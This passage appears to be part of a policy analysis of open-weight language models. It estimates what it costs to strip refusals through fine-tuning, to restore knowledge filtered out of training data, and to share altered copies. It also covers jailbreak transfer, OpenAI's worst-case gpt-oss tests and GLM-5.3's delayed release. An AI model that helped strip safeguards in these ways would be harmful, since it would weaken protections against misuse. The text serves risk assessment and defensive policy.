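Tamirisa and colleagues used a version of this reasoning when they designed TAR. They assumed that no attacker would use a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining, because an attacker with that much could train a model without safeguards. The compute needed to train from scratch sets an upper limit on useful resistance, but attackers usually have options that need much less.

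### What a heavy attack costs

The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* is a good case to price, because it was longer than the attacks in any of the earlier studies its authors compared it with. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about nine hours. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) put the median advertised price of an Nvidia H100, a chip that can run at this speed, at $3.92 an hour in November 2026. Completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At these prices the computing would cost between $24 and $34.

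In the real attack, the chips averaged only about a quarter of the assumed speed, perhaps because of small batches and pauses for testing. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200 chips, apparently for each run. That is 34 chip-hours, or about $157 at Sarı's median H200 price of $4.61 per chip-hour.

An attacker also has to pay for data, expertise and failed attempts. These are rough estimates for the same model.

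| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One run, by the formula | $24–34 | 8.6 hours on one H100 |
| One run, at the reported speed | $157 | 34 hours of H200 time |
| Forty runs, to allow for failures | $6,300 | The number of attempts in a TamperBench search |
| Expertise | $8,000 | Assumes 80 hours of work at $100 an hour |
| Data on the missing subject | Tens of thousands of dollars | A rough figure from O'Brien and colleagues |
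| Training the same model from scratch | $43,000–61,000 | 15,632 hours of H100 time |

Compute for a successful run is the smallest of these costs, and the total would hardly change even if rental prices doubled. Prices do move that much. The H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, according to the history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

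The table describes an attack on a model that lacks the knowledge the attacker wants. Removing refusals is far cheaper, since the attacker needs at most a few hundred examples and can copy a published method. The 2024 estimate for removing them from a 70-billion-parameter model was under $2.50.

For this small model, gathering data and restoring the missing knowledge could cost about as much as training an unfiltered version from scratch. In practice, an attacker would use the unfiltered version that O'Brien's team also released.

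The comparison changes with model size. Fine-tuning a model that uses a trillion weights for every token would take about 145 times as much computing, or between $5,000 and $23,000 per run, while developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. So for the largest models, the option of training from scratch hardly limits how much resistance to fine-tuning would be useful.

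### The next-best route

The most obvious alternative is another open-weight model. If an equally capable one has only ordinary refusal training, C_N is the few dollars it takes to remove its refusals. A strong defense can therefore matter most while the defended model is more capable than other open-weight models. If a comparable undefended model appears six months later, the defense has delayed attackers by about six months. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so a defended model released at the frontier might keep its lead for about that long.

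An attacker could also jailbreak a closed model. This takes little hardware, but the provider may notice, ban the account or fix the weakness. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how many computing operations a jailbreak takes instead of how many attempts. The computing needed to get past a model's safeguards varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. Attacks developed on a substitute model sometimes transferred to the target with a fraction of the computing, which would help attackers who can't see a closed model's weights. C_N may therefore be high for one kind of misuse and low for another, even with the same models available.

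Some attackers also don't need AI. If a search engine or a textbook gives the same help, C_N is close to zero and the open-weight model adds little.

### One altered copy is enough

These calculations assume that each attacker pays to alter a model. In fact, one person can pay the full cost and publish the result.

Suppose tampering costs $20,000 and 10,000 people would like an altered copy. One of them values it at $50,000 and the others at $100 each. If nobody shares, only the first person tampers. If that person publishes the altered model, all 10,000 can have it, and the $20,000 comes to $2 per user. The public copy is then everyone else's next-best route, with a C_N of almost zero.

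To prevent this, a safeguard has to be too expensive for everyone who would share the result, including the most motivated. If 50 people can afford the attack and each independently has a 5 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

Hobbyists who dislike refusals may want credit for removing them, and thousands of models with refusals removed are already public. But someone who has restored weapons knowledge to a model to commit a serious crime has good reason to keep that model private. Shared copies may therefore undermine refusals faster than they undermine pretraining data filtering, though no one has measured the difference.

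Hosting sites can make altered copies harder to find, though Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. The methods they describe for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights could help. People who download a stranger's model also risk getting one that works badly or contains a hidden backdoor. These obstacles probably add much less than $20,000 to the cost of using a public copy.

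### Stopping accidents and casual users

Open-weight models today are close to a fairly stable outcome in which safeguards stop only people who don't try to remove them. The stronger defenses tested so far either damage the model or provide little protection, so a developer who added one would lose users or stop few attackers. Determined attackers already get what they want cheaply, so they have no reason to change their methods.

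Accepting some attacks can be rational for the developer. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied a defender who pays to find and repair weaknesses in an AI system. They proved that deterring every attack can cost more than the harm it would prevent, in which case the defender does better to allow some.

The developer's best choice may still be bad for everyone else. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, when the speed of repairs is fixed, full deterrence is worth buying only up to a price per unit of protection that is proportional to the defender's own losses. If a developer bears a tenth of the harm from misuse and others bear the rest, that maximum price is a tenth of what it would be if the developer bore all the harm.

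More capable models could upset this outcome. If one successful attacker could cause a disaster, a safeguard that stops 99 percent of users would no longer be enough. Current safeguards don't fully provide even this limited protection, because fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken refusals by accident. Defenses such as Booster and CRL have helped in some tests where the fine-tuning data contained little or no harmful material, so they may be more useful against accidental weakening than against deliberate attacks.

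### Matching the next-best route

A developer could instead make tampering hard enough that attackers prefer another route. Attackers would then have no reason to return to tampering, and the developer would gain nothing by making it even harder. No one has shown that a current defense can protect a model's refusals this well while keeping the model useful.

Even a successful defense would need regular reassessment. A new attack could suddenly lower C_T, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A new undefended rival would lower C_N. The defense would then be unnecessary, and any loss of ability it caused would hurt ordinary users without any benefit.

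The effect of one developer's defense also depends on what other developers do. Suppose two equally capable models each cost $50 to strip of refusals. If one developer raises that cost to $5,000, attackers switch to the other model and still pay $50. They have to pay $5,000 only if both developers strengthen their models. Leaving both models weak can therefore be stable, because neither developer achieves anything alone, but so can strengthening both, if each developer cares enough about misuse to keep paying for its defense.

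Making attacks harder would also change who attempts them. Park and Park studied hackers choosing which computer systems to examine. When a system is harder to examine, only people who expect a large benefit still try, and they are more likely to be criminals than researchers who report flaws. Tamper resistance could likewise discourage volunteer testers before it discourages the most dangerous attackers. But Park and Park's case for openness relies on owners fixing the flaws that researchers report, and developers of open-weight models can fix only the next release.

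### Ratings for a stated attacker

A more modest agreement could follow the way safes are rated. A safe with the TL-15 label, which Qi and colleagues cite, is rated to resist fifteen minutes of attack with tools. A buyer can compare that time with the value of the contents and decide whether to pay for more protection.

A similar rating for a language model might certify that an expert with public data, 40 attempts and a total of 10²⁰ operations can't raise the model's score on dangerous biology questions above 35 percent while keeping at least 90 percent of its general ability. That much computing costs about $270 at the speed and advertised H100 price used earlier. Stating the limit in operations, as *Risk Under Pressure* does for jailbreaks, would make attacks easier to compare and let readers recalculate the cost as rental rates change.

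But fifteen minutes of protection is more useful for a safe than for a model. A short delay can stop a burglar, who risks being caught while working. Someone altering a downloaded model can take a month and needs only money and patience. A burglar also has to break into each safe separately, whereas once one person has altered a model, every other attacker can use it.

Ratings would stay useful only if outside testers kept adding new attacks and old ratings expired. Otherwise developers could train their models to withstand the official test and little else. Casper and colleagues warn that developers already have a reason to game evaluations with superficial safeguards because common tampering tests are lacking. Fine-tuning also has no natural limit like the one on changes to an image, so people would have to choose a limit for each rating and defend the choice.

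### Missing knowledge

Pretraining data filtering could lead to a more durable outcome because the attacker has to obtain expert knowledge that few people have written down, and that stays hard to find even if chips become faster and cheaper. The developer also gives up less than with TAR, since the *Deep Ignorance* models kept their general abilities.

This outcome would last only while the missing material stayed hard to get. Attackers would be spared most of the effort if someone released a public dataset of it, a capable rival model trained without filtering, or a copy of the model already retrained on it.

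A filtered model can still use what a search tool finds. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no one has directly tested how much worse a large model is at using search in a field it was never trained on. Human experts find answers online more effectively than nonexperts, so the same may be true of models. If the difference is large, filtering would still hinder an attacker who has a search tool. If it is small, filtering would mainly protect against people who can't find the relevant documents.

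### Protection outside the model

Since users can turn off any filter released with the weights, a developer who wants lasting control has to withhold something. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's server. Attackers may be able to reconstruct or imitate those layers, however, and constant communication with the server slows the model down. Encryption that lets a model run without revealing its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. Locking a model to particular chips requires specialized, secure hardware. None of these methods lets users run the whole model independently, so Casper and colleagues treat them as possible steps before a full release.

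The advantage of such a step is that the developer can still make repairs. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker gives up when

m × μ ≥ vr / c_A.

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds and fixes a weakness before the attacker can use it, and μ is the rate of repair after a successful attack. On the right-hand side, v is the attacker's gain for each month that the attack keeps working, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds a weakness, and c_A is the cost of that effort. Suppose m is 2 a month and μ is 4 a month, so a repair takes about a week on average. Their product is 8, which deters any attacker for whom the right-hand side is 8 or less. For weights that people have already downloaded, μ is effectively zero, so the product is too, however quickly the developer finds weaknesses. A staged release keeps μ above zero only until the weights are fully released or stolen.

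Other protections make an altered model less valuable to an attacker. If software companies have already fixed the flaws that a model can find, the model is less useful to a criminal. Controls on laboratory materials could do the same for biological weapons. These measures lower V in the attacker's condition, so they work equally well whether the help came from a public altered copy, a jailbroken closed model or one trained from scratch. They stay effective as long as people maintain them and attackers don't find a way around them. But they require a step outside the computer or a target that defenders can strengthen. People who make synthetic child sexual abuse images need only the model and a computer, so neither kind of control can stop them from producing the images.

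## What should this record change in decisions to release weights?

Developers should base release decisions on what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, because tests of existing defenses give little reason to expect the safeguards to last. OpenAI measured what gpt-oss could do with its safeguards removed before releasing it in 2025, but few other developers have reported similar tests.

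### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know what a determined attacker could get out of the weights, so they fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is thousands of times what it cost to remove Llama 2's refusals. The team first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further on biology tasks, where it could use a web browser, and on hacking puzzles,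 where it could use a command line.

They compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability level in both areas. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below "High" too.

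| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Usually best, sometimes within the margin of error |
| Four biology tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both at zero without hints | Not compared |

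Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, but wouldn't advance them much. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

These figures could be too high or too low. The team probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over rival open-weight models, because they didn't fine-tune those models in the same way. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete and that they gave the model only simple tools. They also didn't try to restore the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data, which an attacker with that budget might well try to do.

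The cybersecurity result depends on how often an attacker can retry. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, since nobody is watching. On a live network, hundreds of failures would probably give the attacker away.

OpenAI also ran this test itself while deciding whether to release the model. SecureBio and the evaluation group METR gave feedback. Anyone can now fine-tune gpt-oss to check the results, though few outsiders could match OpenAI's resources.

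### What other developers have disclosed

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organization. Six mentioned curating data for safety, with coverage ranging from a few sentences to a full section. Only the gpt-oss documentation included tampering tests. None reported training for tamper resistance, releasing the model in stages, or any method for tracing altered copies. They found much the same for image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes.

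A developer may have run tests without publishing them, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating silence as proof that nothing was done. But people choosing between models can't take unpublished tests into account, and other researchers can't check them for mistakes.

More recent releases suggest that developers still disclose little. Z.AI's model card for its August 2026 model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives scores on 16 benchmarks, three of them for cybersecurity, but no results for refusals or tampering. Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found its model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. The company does say it conducts "robust safety testing," and it withheld the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until testing was complete.

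### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case of a developer delaying open weights because of the model's capabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI announced the model on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls.

The new model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training. Z.AI trained it to find security flaws, but wrote in the model card that the model's cybersecurity ability "developed faster than we expected." These results are Z.AI's own.

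| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws in software) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into working attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved within six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym could be chance, since it comes from a single run on 1,507 tasks, with a sampling error of about 0.9 points. The gains in building attacks are far too large to be chance, although the model remained well behind the best closed models.

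Those gains also show how a worst-case test can mislead. In principle, anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 and had Z.AI's skill and resources could have trained it to the same level. Wallace and colleagues had found that extra cybersecurity training barely improved gpt-oss, but they used only 264 practice puzzles. Z.AI used a much larger and more varied set of tasks, many of them built by AI agents, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI. The two models differ in other ways too, but a tester who fails to make a model more dangerous may not have trained it enough, so a developer needs to leave a margin for what later methods could achieve.

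Z.AI describes the release in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, including through its paid service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. The company acknowledged at launch that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model afterward. The model's Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

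A delay of this kind can help if defenders use it to find and repair flaws before attackers get the model. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. But two weeks is a short time to repair that many, and many organizations take longer to install a repair than a developer takes to write one. The model card gives no results from the safety evaluations. Neither it nor the framework specifies a finding that would have stopped the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluations could have changed the decision.

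Rivals and governments disagree about how much such models matter. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." OpenAI competes with Z.AI, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. A month earlier, the US and UK governments' AI institutes had tested Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. That is reassuring about Kimi K3, but the result can't be assumed to hold for GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on the same benchmark in Z.AI's tests (54.4 percent against Kimi K3's 32.2).

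### Should developers judge a model without its safeguards?

Removing a model's refusals costs a few dollars, and a developer can't recall the weights after release. A developer who releases a model that refuses dangerous requests is therefore, in practice, releasing it without those refusals.

The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework divides potential attackers into ordinary users with published tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organizations with resources like those of an AI company. Only the last two groups can carry out the hardest modifications, but they can publish the modified model for everyone else to use. A developer should therefore measure what the most capable attackers could get from the model, even if there are few of them. The framework also recommends a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, since a company can't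 monitor or ban people who run the weights themselves.

Critics can reply that a worst-case test doesn't measure harm. A search engine would look dangerous too if judged only by what a malicious expert could do with it. The test gives the upper end of what is possible, and a developer still has to estimate how many people would try, how many would succeed, and what they could have done without the model.

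I think that reply is a good reason to do more than a worst-case test, but it doesn't support going back to testing only the version that refuses.

### Should they judge it by what it adds?

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The argument for using it is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it denies researchers and businesses the benefits. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could not intervene after release.

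The main objection is that small additions accumulate. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can greatly increase the total risk even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose the yearly chance of some serious misuse is 1 percent, and each new release raises it by a tenth of its current level. The first release adds only 0.1 percentage points. After 20 releases, the chance is

1% × 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7%.

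If each developer compares its model only with the latest rival, none of the 20 releases looks alarming, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

The risk grows this way only if each model gives attackers something new. Ten equally capable models may be little more dangerous than one. Releases that extend what altered open-weight models can do therefore need the closest attention. A developer can spot accumulating risk by also comparing its model with those available at a fixed earlier date. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk for the same reason.

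The choice of baseline can also distort the comparison. A new model with its refusals intact will look safe next to an older one that has lost them, so developers should compare altered copies of both. Closed models make a doubtful baseline. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent the most that attackers might get from the public model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. But the public never had that version, and OpenAI can ban people who misuse the one it offers.

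The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework recommends intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. But once the best closed models are dangerous, a model well below them might be dangerous too. Used alone, this scale would relax the requirements for open-weight models whenever closed models improved. The framework needs its separate limits on unacceptable capabilities to prevent this.

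### Is modest resistance worth having?

Many people who might misuse a model won't put much effort into it, and Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards. The framework makes a similar case for releasing separate filters with the weights. Anyone can switch them off, but they help honest developers avoid accidents and give them something to build on. Casper and colleagues argue that several imperfect measures can together reduce risk substantially.

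However, once one person removes a safeguard and shares the altered model, others can simply use that copy, and the stronger defenses have tended to damage the model. A developer who trusts a defense may also release a model that it would otherwise have withheld, and if the defense is weak, this does more harm than having no defense.

Wallace and colleagues suggested that future releases might depend on methods that stop users from training a model for certain tasks. Their examples included self-destructing models, Booster and TAR. Later tests of Booster and TAR give little support for relying on either. A developer can still add an inexpensive safeguard for the sake of ordinary users, but shouldn't count it as a reason to release a more dangerous model unless outsiders have tested it and found that it withstands attacks at a stated budget.

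Pretraining data filtering deserves somewhat more credit, because an attacker has to find the missing material. A worst-case test should still include an attempt to put the knowledge back.

### What would the world lose without open weights?

The most concrete argument for releasing weights is their use in defense. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate a 2026 breach of its systems involving OpenAI's models, because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests. Investigators need to examine malicious code and reconstruct attacks, and a filter may not be able to tell that work from an actual attack. With an open-weight model, they don't need a provider's permission.

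Releasing weights also helps research and competition. Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, and outsiders can check a developer's safety claims by attacking the model. Most of the re-tests that exposed weak defenses would have been impossible without the weights. New companies can also build on existing models. Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

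The economic value is harder to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a forecast that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 percent to national GDPs in the long run, but found few studies of open-weight models. Open-source software, which anyone can read and rebuild, may be a poor guide to the value of models whose training data is secret.

A model that helps a program's maintainers find flaws also helps criminals find them, and defenders have to repair every serious flaw while an attacker needs only one. Developers can give defenders early access without publishing the weights, but then the developer decides who counts as a defender and may leave out small organizations or those in certain countries.

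The Hugging Face case supports open release, but it doesn't show that every new model needs to be released immediately, because GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough for the job. Defenders would lose more from a ban on open weights than from a delay of some months in releasing the most capable ones.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework combines these considerations in three zones.

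| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies that someone has maliciously altered | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of reported problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a limit in an area such as cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

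The definition of the green zone matters most. A model qualifies only if both the original and its altered copies are acceptable. The record on fine-tuning supports this standard over one that only requires the model to refuse dangerous requests at release.

Developers using the framework assign a zone by weighing four things together, without a formula: where and how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what they could get from it by fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next, if software companies had repaired the flaws it can find or laboratories had tightened their controls. This flexibility is sensible, but it also makes it easier for a developer to reach the answer it wants. Published limits and outside review would make that harder.

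For a model in the yellow zone, more safety training before the weights are released is unlikely to be enough. Delaying the release has to give defenders time to prepare, or give the developer evidence that the model is less dangerous than it feared. Otherwise, the risk will be the same when the delay ends.

Under the framework, developers should also repeat their tests after a significant change to the training data, the later stages of training, the tools a model can use or the way they release it. For example, further training alone gave GLM-5.3 more than double its predecessor's score on ExploitBench. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can only work with hosting sites, security teams and others to limit the damage.

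### Options between closed and open

Developers can grant several kinds of access before they publish the weights, or instead of publishing them.

| Option | What people get | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | They send requests to a model on the developer's machines | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | They also train their own version there | Yes |
| Vetted access | Approved researchers, auditors or security teams test the model in controlled settings | Yes |
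| Gated download | Approved users receive the weights | Not reliably |
| Full release | Anyone can download the weights | No |

A staged release moves through some of these options in turn. Casper and colleagues recommend it because developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans while they still have control. They add that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a trial would usually not want to restrict the training data, since the trial is meant to show what people would do with open weights.

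Such a trial would catch accidents and careless misuse better than serious crime. Someone planning an attack has good reason to wait until the weights can be downloaded rather than reveal the plan to the developer. Weeks without an incident are therefore weak evidence that a full release is safe, and developers still need to attack the model themselves.

Gated download is the least stable of these options because a single leak turns it into a full release, though it gives researchers everything they need to study tampering. Vetted access on the developer's own machines avoids that risk and can still support this research if the developer lets testers fine-tune the model and inspect its activations. Testers who can only send prompts would miss the attacks that matter most for open weights.

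One developer's restraint also achieves little if another publishes a comparable model. Özcan and colleagues point out that, without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose that all developers widen access to a model only as it passes stricter safety assessments.

### What the rules say about modified models

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice completed in July 2025 helps developers comply. Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which have all released open weights, among the signatories. According to the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, the code covers openly licensed models that pose "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm). Their providers are expected to evaluate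 them, test them against adversaries, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections.

Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The fine-tuning experiments showed that removing refusals barely affects generality or capabilities, so its legal effect would depend on whether regulators thought it significantly raised systemic risk. They would also have to find the person responsible, who may have uploaded the altered copy anonymously. Özcan and colleagues report that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

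Özcan and colleagues found that, as of July 2025, the United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models. President Biden's 2023 executive order had set reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The risk management guidelines from NIST, the federal standards agency, are voluntary. Axios reported that by August 2026 the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones.

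China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. In more recent guidance, TC260, a national standards committee, addresses open models directly. It calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with downloading a model, and specify prohibited uses.

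License prohibitions are hard to enforce. Meta's license barred military use of its models, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes. According to the framework, restrictions also often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be held accountable when someone alters an open-weight model and causes harm with it.
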